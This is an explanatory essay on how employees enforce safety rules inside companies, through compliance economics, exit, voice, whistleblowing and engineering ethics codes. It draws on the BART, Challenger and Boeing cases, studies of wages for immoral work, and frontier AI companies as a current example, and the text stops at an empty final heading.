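# Engineers, scientists and employees as enforcers of safety rules inside companies

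## How employees can hold a company to a safety rule

Governments enforce most safety rules on companies from outside, through inspectors, courts and fines. Insiders, meaning current or former employees and contractors with firsthand knowledge of what a company does, can enforce them too. An engineer can refuse to approve a design that failed a required test, and a former manager can tell a regulator that a required test never took place. A safety rule here is any standard meant to prevent serious harm, including laws, treaty duties, professional norms and the commitments a company publishes about its own conduct.

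The main case today is frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that states often have more reason to rely on powerful AI companies than to constrain them. On this view, government cannot secure responsible development alone, and the researchers and engineers who build the systems are a further check. The idea is much older than AI and rests on a simple account of why companies obey rules.

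### The sum a company does

That account comes from the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice, in which a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) applies the same reasoning to firms, which treat fines like any other business cost. A firm complies only if compliance costs no more than the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost to the firm if it is.

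Staff change this sum in two ways. They raise the chance of detection, because they know things that inspectors do not. They can also impose costs of their own, whether or not anyone has broken a law. A company that weighs only its own interest will then break a safety rule when

**G > pF + S**

G is the money the company saves or earns by breaking the rule. The chance that an authority detects and penalises the breach is p, and F is what the company then loses in fines, damages and business. S is the losses that staff impose directly through resignations, stalled work and bad publicity.

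Suppose that skipping a required test would bring a company $100 million, and that a penalty would cost it $500 million. Inspectors working alone have a 5% chance of finding out. The expected penalty is $25 million, and if staff do nothing the company cheats and expects to come out $75 million ahead. Now suppose that insiders who know about the test might report it, and that this raises p to 30%. The expected penalty becomes $150 million and the company runs the test. The balance tips at 20%. (How many insiders produce what chance of detection is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

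A legislature that wanted the same result without insiders would have to raise F to more than $2 billion, which may not be possible. Statutes often cap fines, as Heyes points out, and severe penalties that courts rarely use can look capricious. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns, and some large corporations put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which further limits the fine that can be collected. There is usually more room to raise p.

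*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues for the importance of detection, using illustrative figures for an Indian data-protection law. Compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a breach that the regulator punishes costs 2.5 billion in fines and another billion in reputational damage. At those figures, compliance is cheaper if the chance of a breach being detected and punished is at least 2.9%. Deterrence therefore depends mainly on whether the regulator can detect breaches, and a larger fine would add little.

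That conclusion depends on a penalty far larger than the gain. If breaking the rule brings $600 million and the penalty is $500 million, the company comes out ahead even when detection is certain. AI may well produce such cases. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, observe that firms and even states could benefit greatly from breaking any law if doing so gave them an advantage in AI development. When G exceeds F, only S or a higher penalty set by lawmakers can make up the difference, however good detection is.

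S matters most obviously when the conduct is lawful. Suppose a company has publicly promised three months of testing before each release, no law requires it, and breaking the promise would again bring $100 million. Then p and the expected penalty are zero, so the company keeps its promise only if S is at least $100 million. If twenty senior researchers would leave at a cost of $2 million each, their departure would delay the next product at a cost of $40 million, and press reports would lose the company a customer worth $30 million, then S is $110 million and the company keeps its promise. If only five people would leave, quietly, and colleagues could cover their work, S is $10 million, which is too little to stop the company from breaking it. S also adds to any expected penalty. With p at 10% in the first example, the expected penalty is $50 million, so staff need to supply only the other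 $50 million.

More precisely, the company compares what happens if it breaks the rule with what happens if it keeps it. Beri and Baker note that if false reports succeed often enough, firms will expect a fine whatever they do and will lose their reason to comply. If p is 30% for a guilty company and 10% for an innocent one, the deterrent in the first example is only 20% of $500 million, or $100 million, which just matches the gain. The same holds for S. If staff would protest as strongly against a careful release as against a careless one, their protests give the company no reason to take care.

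### Do companies really calculate like this?

Some research suggests that firms comply more than the inequality predicts. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), writing on paper mills, describe a puzzle of "excessive" compliance, in which most firms appear to comply even though penalties are limited and the incentive to comply therefore seems limited too. Researchers outside economics have explained this by social norms and company culture.

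Part of the puzzle may arise because firms comply less than official records suggest. These records often class a plant as compliant because nobody has shown otherwise, and Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually complied. In *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, Nyborg and Telle (2006) examined Norwegian enforcement data and found a pattern much closer to the standard account. Minor violations were widespread where enforcement was lax, while serious violations, which carried a credible threat of harsh punishment, were rarer.

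Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers at 34 electroplating and chemical companies in two American states. Of the electroplaters, most of them small firms, 90% said the threat of fines and prison was a powerful motive for their industry. Punishment worried large chemical companies much less. Most of those sensitive about their reputation went well beyond the law, to manage risk and to protect their "social licence to operate", meaning the public's willingness to put up with them. Almost half of all respondents also gave moral or civic reasons for complying. The sample is small, and managers have some motive to flatter themselves when they explain their own good conduct. But the difference between small and large firms suggests that a large company with a reputation to lose may fear publicity, which its staff can cause, more than fines.

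The interviews also suggest that p, F and S are best read as managers' rough impressions. In a companion survey of 233 firms, Gunningham and colleagues found that most respondents did not closely follow or remember the penalties that other firms in their industry had received. This is even more of a problem for S, because no statute specifies how much a walkout will harm the company. A protest that surprises management may punish a breach, but it comes too late to deter it and mainly affects the next decision.

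### Exit, voice and leaks

The two most familiar ways for employees to hold a company to a safety rule are exit and voice, terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when an organisation they deal with gets worse. Exit means refusing a job or leaving one because of what the company does. Voice means staying and objecting, in anything from a private complaint to a public petition.

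Resigning puts pressure on a company mainly because the company has to replace the person and make up the lost work. Resignations convey little about what is wrong, because people resign for many reasons and a manager can choose which one to believe. Employees who speak up can explain the problem, but a manager can ignore them with little consequence unless they have some leverage. Often that leverage is the ability to leave, so a manager will listen to an engineer who could start elsewhere next week but may ignore one with no other offer.

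Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would have objected loudest, tend to leave first. Washington Monthly quotes his remark that the managers of a "lazy monopoly" may want to offer some way out to people "whose voice might be uncomfortable". Its example is a failing public school district, where the parents who would have pressed hardest for reform moved their children to private schools. Resigning over safety can have the same effect. The company suffers a one-time loss, and afterwards one fewer person inside is watching and willing to complain.

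A third route is leaking, in which an employee gives internal information to outsiders, usually the press, without permission. The leaker can keep their job, and perhaps stay anonymous, while the company bears the publicity. A leak can therefore raise S when the conduct is lawful, and also raise p when a regulator reads the story. Leaks also give management a reason to tell staff less in future.

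Whistleblowing overlaps with these routes. It means an insider reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the company. A warning to the board is therefore both whistleblowing and voice, while a leak of product plans is not whistleblowing. Whistleblowers often report internally first and then go outside. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 well-known whistleblowers, half made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last one to an outside party.

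### What has to hold

For any of this to enter the company's sum, five things must hold:

1. Staff see the conduct.
2. They judge it wrong.
3. They are willing to act.
4. They can act at a cost they can bear.
5. The company cannot easily do without them or ignore them.

All five conditions must hold, and strength in one does not make up for the failure of another. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding for a given employee, all five would hold only about a third of the time. A large staff makes it more likely that all five hold for at least one employee, but not if the same condition fails for everyone. Later sections test these conditions against evidence ranging from engineering codes to protests at AI companies.

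Employees are clearly better placed than inspectors to see violations. Heyes describes how firms can invest in "uninspectability", for instance by adding clean dummy areas to a plant so that a spot check is less likely to hit the dirty part, or by buying land around the site to keep remote sensors at a distance. Neither tactic hides the dirty part from the people who work there. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study worked for the organisation at fault. But a company can also hide things from its staff by dividing the work so that few people see all of it.

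Seeing a breach is of little use if employees don't recognise that anything is wrong. Beri and Baker expect some breaches of AI rules to be hard to recognise, since an employee may not be able to tell whether an unreleased system already counts as high-risk. Moral judgement matters a great deal, because at least 87% of the whistleblowers in their sample acted at least partly for moral reasons. That judgement can weaken across a whole workforce through sorting, when the people who object least to a kind of work move into the jobs that involve it. It can also weaken when employees believe they are in a race, where rivals will build the same thing anyway and stopping alone only gives them the lead.

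Even staff who are sure that something is wrong may keep quiet if they expect nothing to come of speaking up. In famous whistleblowing cases, between 40% and 83% of the whistleblowers had to overcome doubt that anyone would act on their report. The range is wide because many of the records lack this information. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, lawsuits or other harm done to an insider for objecting or reporting. Roughly half saw their careers damaged. Whistleblower protections, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines as legal safeguards that prohibit such retaliation, aim to reduce this risk. Because all these figures come from cases in which someone spoke up, they cannot show how often people who knew stayed silent.

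How easily a company can do without employees who object depends on the labour market. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) used the framework of exit and voice to explain that AI staff had substantial bargaining power because their employers were less able to withstand a failure to reach agreement. Reis also points to high demand for AI talent and a limited supply, but finds signs that worker resistance has lessened in recent years, so scarcity alone does not seem to produce action. Scarce staff can also leave easily, and Hirschman's argument suggests that some will do so instead of objecting. Not everyone who works on AI has this leverage. A company that would struggle to replace a leading researcher may be able to replace a data-labelling contractor within days, even if the contractor noticed the problem first.

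## Engineering codes and the duty to put public safety first

An employee who thinks a product is unsafe has to decide, often alone, whether the danger is serious enough to risk a job over. A professional code of ethics is meant to make that decision easier. The profession writes down in advance what its members owe the public, so an engineer who refuses to approve a design can cite a duty that colleagues share. Codes therefore mostly affect whether staff judge the conduct wrong and how much they risk by acting.

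### What the codes require

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes the best-known US code for licensed engineers. The first canon in the July 2019 version requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Engineers must also serve their employers as "faithful agents or trustees" and keep their secrets, but "paramount" means that the duty to the public prevails when the two conflict.

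The code also covers engineers whose managers or clients overrule them. If the decision endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate", so warning the employer is not always enough. Engineers may approve only documents that conform to applicable standards. If an employer insists on a plan that does not conform, the code goes further and requires them to notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

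Engineers may not reveal information without consent unless the law or the code allows it. In one case, an engineer had agreed to keep findings confidential and so told no outside party about safety violations. NSPE's ethics board rejected confidentiality as an excuse and held that the engineer had acted unethically.

Two other codes cover most people who build computer systems. Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also agree to hold public safety paramount and "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) asks computing professionals to report any signs of risk that might result in harm. It says they may need to "blow the whistle" if leaders do nothing. It also warns that careless reports can cause harm, so members should assess the situation before reporting.

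Under the ACM code, members should protect confidential information unless it is evidence of a breach of the law, of the code, or of "organizational regulations", in which case they may disclose it to appropriate authorities. The code would therefore permit a researcher who could show that a company had skipped tests required by its own safety policy to report it, though an employment contract might not. The code also calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently or not deploy it.

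### Licences and signatures

A code has more force if breaking it can end a career. US states license professional engineers, and a state board can suspend or revoke the licence of one who approves unsafe work. An engineer whose employer presses them to approve such work then risks their livelihood by agreeing as well as by refusing. Expulsion from a professional society is a much milder threat, because the former member can usually keep their job.

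Licences matter most where the law requires a licensed engineer's signature. State laws commonly require one on plans for structures such as bridges and public buildings, and the project cannot lawfully go ahead without it. In the inequality from the previous section, most checks work by increasing what a company stands to lose from a breach, but a required signature can prevent the company from gaining anything until a licensed engineer signs.

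The company can look for another engineer to sign. If it can ask ten licensed engineers, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one who agrees. NSPE's code makes this harder, since engineers may not sign plans prepared outside their direction and control. An outsider who wanted to approve a rejected design would first have to take charge of the work, and would then be responsible for it.

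Many engineers never have this power. Most US states exempt at least some engineers who work in-house for manufacturers from the licence requirement. In another NSPE ethics case, the engineer had no authority over the managers responsible, none of whom had an engineering degree. State law did not require the engineer's signature, and the federal mine safety regulator seemed uninterested in the facilities concerned unless there was an accident. The engineer still had the full duty to protect the public, but very few means of enforcing it.

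Most software and AI staff are in the same position or a weaker one. Nobody in the United States needs an engineering licence to write ordinary commercial software or train an AI model, and no licensed engineer has to sign off on either before a company releases it. The national council of licensing boards introduced a software engineering exam in 2013, but fewer than a hundred people took it in the first five sittings, and the council dropped it in 2019.

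Membership of a society is voluntary too, and the sanctions are light. Under ACM's enforcement procedures, the heaviest penalty is expulsion, and when a case goes to the full council, three-quarters of its members must vote for any sanction. The procedures also forbid retaliation against people who report violations in good faith, but ACM can discipline only its own members, so it cannot punish a manager who has never joined.

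### The BART engineers

An engineering society can also use its code to defend members against their employers. The most public test of this began at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. Its trains were to run under automatic control at up to 80 miles an hour.

Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* gives the fullest account, based on more than 40 letters, memos, reports and news articles. Unger later helped lead the campaign for the three engineers, so he was not a neutral observer, but independent studies confirmed the technical part of the account.

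Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had been writing memos about the train control system since at least April 1969. In one report he predicted that, in the full system, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Blankenzee, a programmer analyst who worked with him, got vague replies to his own memos and warnings not to become a "troublemaker". In another department Bruder, an electrical engineer, objected to how contractors' work was supervised and to opening dates he thought unrealistic, but his managers did not respond.

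Late in 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. Helix raised the matter with other directors and then released it to the press. In February 1972 the board heard both sides at a public meeting and voted ten to two to back management. Management worked out who Helix's informants were, and in early March told them to resign or be fired. They refused, and BART dismissed them without written reasons.

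Bruder had already telephoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers, whose local chapter looked into the complaints and found them sound. BART's leaders would not meet the society, so the society sent a report to the state senate, and the legislature opened an investigation. On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a train ran past the end of the station at Fremont and several people were injured. Unger's later encyclopedia entry, *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, traces the crash to a short circuit that corrupted a speed command, so the train sped up when it should have slowed down.

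The official studies confirmed the engineers' warnings, but the legislature's investigators did not mention the three men who had prompted the inquiry. Some officers of the California society, including the president who had first helped Bruder, accused the local chapter of breaking a rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter, but by the end of 1972 the society had withdrawn from the affair, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the engineering firms running the project. Roy Anderson, who had investigated for the chapter, asked in *Ethical professionals without support* (Anderson, 1974) whether engineering societies, as they were then organised, could protect members who put the public first, and concluded that they "probably" could not.

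In January 1975 the IEEE filed a brief supporting the engineers in their lawsuit against BART. It took no side on the facts but argued that every engineer's employment contract contains an implied promise to protect public safety. If a court accepted this, an employer that fired an engineer for keeping the promise would be in breach of contract. Shortly afterwards BART offered a settlement, reportedly of $75,000. The three engineers had sued for $885,000, but they were short of money and had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. They accepted the offer, and no court ruled on the IEEE's argument.

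BART lost little directly by firing three engineers who turned out to be right. The public benefited because their warnings led to outside scrutiny of the control system. The engineers took one to two years to rebuild their careers.

In 1978 the IEEE set up procedures to help members whose employers punished them for following its code, and in 1996 it added an ethics hotline. A group of former committee members and other volunteers wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute* that the IEEE's leadership closed the hotline and the other support services in 1997 and 1998 and removed the people who had promoted them. In 2005 the board barred its ethics committee from getting involved in disputes between employees and employers. The group, which wanted the services back, had found no published justification.

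Elden (2015), in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice*, suggests that directors may have wanted to protect employers. He also notes that under the earlier system, the IEEE stepped in during its three major cases only after the company had fired the engineer. Such support may reduce the harm engineers suffer for speaking up, but a nervous employee cannot count on it beforehand.

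### The night before the Challenger launch

BART's managers ignored their engineers for years. Managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the solid rocket boosters for NASA's space shuttle, agreed with their engineers at first but changed their minds the same evening, according to the 1986 report of the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. Thiokol's engineers knew that hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights, and suspected that cold made the rubber too stiff to seal quickly. In July 1985 one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, warned management in a memo that a seal failure could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew. On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger was due to launch, forecasters expected the temperature to fall well below freezing overnight.

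That evening the engineers held a teleconference with NASA. They recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight, and Thiokol's managers supported them. NASA officials attacked the recommendation. The evidence was incomplete, since gas had also leaked past a seal on a much warmer flight. One NASA manager said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against the contractor's objection, so at that point Thiokol could have stopped the launch.

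Thiokol asked to leave the call for a few minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again but did not persuade the managers. The senior manager present then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund joined the other three managers in approving the launch, without a vote among the engineers. When NASA asked for the decision in writing, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, and a vice president in Utah signed instead.

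Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

McDonald's refusal shows that requiring a signature is a weak safeguard when the company can choose who signs. The rule required approval from Thiokol, which any suitably senior manager could give. If the law had required the signature of the engineer responsible for the joint, the managers would have had to persuade that engineer.

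It is less clear that NSPE's rule for overruled engineers would have helped. The engineers' employer and the client's representatives on the call already knew of the danger, so the remaining step was to notify some other appropriate authority, late at night and hours before the launch. The NASA officials who made the final decision were such an authority, and they had not heard about the objection. But the engineers had no established way to reach them, and the rule would not have provided one.

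Boisjoly and McDonald told the commission what had happened. Thiokol then removed McDonald from his job, but restored him to a senior role after an outcry in Congress. He later led the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly left the company and did not return to the industry.

### Aircraft makers' employees who certify for the regulator

US aviation law gives some employees the formal power that the Thiokol engineers lacked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every design, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do part of the work. A Boeing engineer may approve a design or witness a test on the FAA's behalf while remaining on Boeing's payroll. This arrangement is probably the closest existing model for a rule requiring AI companies' own staff to sign off on safety tests.

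The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, describes how more than 1,000 people at Boeing carried out tasks delegated by the FAA. While doing these tasks, each person was legally distinct from Boeing and had to act independently of it. Boeing had to ensure that their other duties and interference from others did not affect the work.

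Congress ordered the review after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. Critics in Congress said that managers had put undue pressure on employees to approve work done for the FAA (Fortune, 2024). An internal Boeing survey from 2016, which a House committee cited in its investigation of the crashes, lends this some support. Of the certifiers who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

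These percentages cover only those who chose to answer, and respondents who felt pressure did not necessarily approve an unsafe part. Boeing repeated the survey in 2019 and 60% of recipients responded, compared with the 30–40% typical of such surveys, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*. The company did not release the full results, so it is hard to say whether matters had improved.

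In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of its certifiers from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave the certifiers an ombudsperson to consult. The FAA panel, which drew on more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, judged that these changes had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salary and the order of furloughs. CNN reported in *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024) that some certifiers told the panel managers had treated them differently or reassigned them after they made decisions against Boeing's interest.

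The wider workforce felt pressure too. In a May 2024 survey of Boeing employees, obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), only 47% agreed that schedule pressures did not cause their team to lower its standards.

In 2020, Congress also passed a law telling the FAA to require manufacturers to adopt a code of ethics making clear that safety is their highest priority. The panel acknowledged that regulating what that phrase means in daily operations may be difficult. It also calculated from Boeing's published pay formula that product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual executive bonus for 2022, so managers could reasonably have doubted that safety was their highest priority in practice.

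### An experiment with the ACM code

Most software developers have neither a certifier's authority nor a licence, so a code of ethics can influence them mainly through their own judgement. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

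Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and let them open the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios by choosing between two actions or answering that they were unsure. The scenarios covered topics such as user data, code quality and the responsibility to report a problem. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and reduced the car's pollution only during them.

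The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The result did not change when the researchers excluded students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. Both groups had heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM code with a general reminder rather than with no reminder at all. In some scenarios, almost everyone gave the same answer, so the ACM code had little room to improve decisions. When asked whether to take source code home on a personal drive, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at work instead.

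The samples were also small. In the scenario about reporting, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose the first of the two options, compared with 59% of those who did not. That gap could easily be due to chance, but with groups of about 50, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 25 percentage points or more. It therefore rules out a large effect but not a modest one. McNamara and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured what people said they would do, and participants answered without having to defy a manager or risk their salary.

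A side result may be more useful. When asked if any scenario reminded them of the news, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have written the cheating software. The other students were more willing to write it. The researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, so students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway, but a vivid case may well teach more than a list of principles.

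Other research is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues pooled decades of research on unethical choices at work. They found that merely having a code had no detectable effect, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. There are similar doubts about ethics teaching. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates, most of whom put factors such as pay and location ahead of ethical issues when looking for work.

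### Are codes toothless?

Critics conclude that codes achieve little. Abdalla and colleagues quote one who calls AI ethics principles "meaningless, isolated, toothless". The critics are largely right about computing if they mean that professional societies have little power to punish anyone.

But a code can help an objector even if nobody punishes violators. McNamara and colleagues note that it can give employees a reason to decline an unethical task. It is easier to tell a manager "my profession doesn't allow this" than "I think you are wrong", and the first answer encourages colleagues to say the same. At BART, Bruder could take his complaint to fellow engineers, who judged it by a standard they already accepted. They found that the three had acted in the public interest, which made it harder to dismiss the three as malcontents.

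A code can also give employees some support in court. The IEEE's argument for the BART engineers reappeared in later cases. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that employees may sue if an employer fires them for refusing to violate a clear mandate of public policy, and that a professional code may sometimes express such a policy. But the protection was narrow. Grace Pierce, a doctor who had opposed testing a drug that contained saccharin, lost because the court found that the code she relied on did not clearly forbid the research. Employees usually have a stronger case under a specific whistleblower law.

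The Volkswagen case suggests that a shared standard could matter most when managers refuse to act on a concern. Engineers there objected to management but did not take their concerns to the authorities. Under NSPE's or ACM's rule, an engineer whose manager refuses to act should consider going further. It is unknown whether reading that rule would have changed anyone's mind, and the Challenger engineers' experience suggests that people also need to know whom to call.

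To share a standard, people have to know about it, and it has to be precise enough for colleagues to agree on when someone has broken it. Only 39 of the 105 professionals in McNamara and colleagues' sample said they had known that ACM had a code. A structural engineer who refuses to approve a beam can point to a published load requirement, and another engineer can check the calculation. An AI researcher who relies on ACM's call for "extraordinary care" has no comparable number unless the company or a legislature has set one.

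## Refusing the work and leaving

An engineer without sign-off authority can still turn down a job or leave it. This rarely makes the work impossible, since somebody else will usually do it for enough money, but it does make the work more expensive. How much more depends on who else is available.

### What refusal costs a company

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, give a simple model of this cost. A worker accepts a job if

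**w − c − θI ≥ u**

Here w is the pay and c is the cost of effort. I is how immoral people perceive the job to be, and θ (theta) is how much this worker minds doing such work. The worker compares the result with u, the value of the best alternative, which may be another job or no job. Someone whose θ is zero treats a tobacco company like any other employer, while everyone else needs extra pay of θI to work there.

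In this model, "immoral" only means that people generally see the work as immoral. Breaking a safety rule raises I if the company's staff and applicants find out and disapprove.

Suppose ten equally good candidates would all do an ordinary job for the same salary. The first would do an objectionable version of it for no extra pay, the second would need an extra $5,000 a year, the third $10,000, and so on up to $45,000 for the tenth. A company that needs four people must offer the extra $15,000 that the fourth requires. It cannot easily tell who would have accepted less, so it pays all four the same, which adds $60,000 a year to its wage bill. A company that needs eight people pays each of them an extra $35,000, or $280,000 in all, which is almost five times as much for twice as many people.

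Leaving therefore hurts a company more when talent is scarce. With twenty candidates, two at each level, the company could fill eight posts for a premium of $15,000. If it needed only one of the original ten candidates, it would pay no premium, even though the other nine dislike the work. The premium depends on the last person the company has to hire, so the strongest objectors affect it only if the company needs them.

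In the inequality from the first section, this premium is part of S, the losses that staff impose directly. It is often a small part. An extra $280,000 a year will not deter a company that stands to gain $100 million. But the model leaves out the cost of disruption because it assumes that equally good replacements are available. A company whose leading researchers resign in the middle of a project loses months of work and also pays more for their replacements.

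### Do people really give up pay?

Schneider and colleagues first looked for the premium in Swiss wages. They asked 177 university students to rate the morality of 20 industries, including gambling, tobacco and weapons, and compared the ratings with labour force survey data from 2010 to 2016. They adjusted for factors including workers' age, experience and duties, and the size of the industry. An industry that scored one standard deviation worse on morality paid 14.8% more per hour.

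The researchers had chosen those industries themselves, so they asked assistants who did not know the hypothesis to pick a second set. The premium for that set was 7.4% using students' ratings and 9.1% using ratings from a broadly representative sample of 303 people. Some of these industries may still pay more for reasons the data do not capture. For example, moneylending, which the students rated poorly, may attract people with skills that a labour force survey does not record.

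To isolate the effect of morality, the researchers created a laboratory labour market with 240 participants. Participants first played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, possibly at the expense of another player and a charity. The researchers classed the 66 who lied for gain, and never against their own interest, as less scrupulous and the other 174 as more scrupulous.

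Participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for jobs advising a client on which of ten options to choose. Nine of the options earned the client one Swiss franc (about a dollar) and added enough to a UNICEF donation to treat one child for malaria. The tenth earned the client nothing and took one treatment away. In some markets the job was to recommend one of the good options. In others it was to recommend the harmful option and state in writing that it would save the most children.

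In the harmful markets, the more scrupulous participants offered to work 62% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. About a fifth of the more scrupulous group never offered to work at any wage. Almost everyone in the harmless markets offered to work in every round, so the two groups did not differ in how much they generally wanted to earn money. Harmful work paid an average of 2.58 francs more per round, a large premium when the wage for harmless work was falling towards 2.90 francs. The gap grew over time, even though those who refused could see how much the others were earning.

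Refusing also prevented some harm in this experiment. Firms in the harmful markets filled fewer than four jobs per round on average, while the harmless markets settled at six. Participants may therefore have refused simply to prevent harm, and it was unclear whether they would still refuse if someone else was certain to take the job.

A second experiment, with 354 participants, removed that reason. Each market had exactly four of these jobs per round, and simulated workers filled any that people refused. In the harmful version, a worker chose a false statement about gun deaths to show to Americans in a later survey. The worker also moved money from a donation for Everytown for Gun Safety to one for the National Rifle Association, which opposes tighter gun laws. The usual transfer was 0.60 francs, but a worker could give up 0.20 francs of pay to reduce it to 0.40. The simulated workers always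 moved the full amount.

So taking the job could reduce the total harm, but refusing it could not. People who cared only about consequences should have wanted this work as much as a beneficial version of it, in which workers chose a true statement and moved money the other way. The more scrupulous participants avoided it anyway. They offered to do the harmful work 79% of the time, compared with 97% for the less scrupulous, who were 21.5 percentage points more likely to get it. The two groups behaved alike in the beneficial markets. Harmful work paid about half a franc more than beneficial or neutral work, each of which paid close to half a franc by the end.

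One participant asked to leave the session altogether and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the final donations.

A good number of participants in this experiment refused a job even though they knew somebody else would do it. That is the usual argument against refusing, but many people apparently mind taking part in harm as well as the harm itself, and a company cannot remove that objection by pointing to its competitors. However, the sums were tiny, and after each round everyone in the market saw photographs of who had taken which job. The experiment therefore does not show how many people would give up half their salary when few others would notice.

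### Who is left inside

Exit also changes who works at a company. In the example with ten candidates, the company that hires four gets the four who mind the work least. The six who would have objected most never join, so they cannot complain to a manager or notice a skipped test. Hirschman worried that the most critical people leave first, but this sorting can keep them from joining at all.

Schneider and colleagues found signs of this outside their artificial markets. Several days before the first experiment, participants rated their willingness to work in various industries and for 26 well-known companies and charities. Those who later lied for gain were more willing than the others to work for employers that a separate group had rated as immoral. These were only stated preferences, but participants who were more willing to work in industries rated as immoral also took more of the harmful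 jobs in the laboratory.

A company with a bad reputation therefore pays more for its staff but faces less resistance from them. Leaving puts the most pressure on a company that has only recently begun to behave badly. Suppose the company in the example has hired its four people at a premium of $15,000 and then makes the work twice as objectionable. The premiums they need double to $0, $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, so two of the four will leave unless the company raises their pay. If it had instead employed all ten candidates on ordinary work and then switched to the original objectionable work without raising pay, nine would have had reason to leave.

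Schneider and colleagues found that people in harmful jobs paid to reduce the harm about 34% of the time, while people in beneficial jobs paid the same amount to increase the benefit only about 17% of the time. They had expected sorting to make harmful work more harmful, because the people who took it would do less to soften it. Higher wages seem to explain part of the difference, since people who earn more can better afford a good deed. Adjusting for wages shrank the difference to about 10 points, which was not statistically significant. Workers in harmful jobs may also have wanted to make up for having taken them.

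This is mildly reassuring, but people in harmful jobs still did the full damage about two-thirds of the time. Once hired, scrupulous workers were more likely to take the costly moral action, at 40% compared with 16% for the others. A harmful employer that lost its scrupulous applicants would lose the people most inclined to limit the damage. The experiment also gave every worker a private, guaranteed way to reduce harm for a fifth of a franc, whereas an employee who wants to delay a product launch has to persuade other people and may lose far more.

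Sorting can also help a company at first and later make it vulnerable to departures. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that the company's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). A company that recruits people by promising to be careful gets staff who care about that promise and may leave if the company breaks it. Its S is larger than that of a company that made no such promise, at least until those people leave.

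### What people say and what they do

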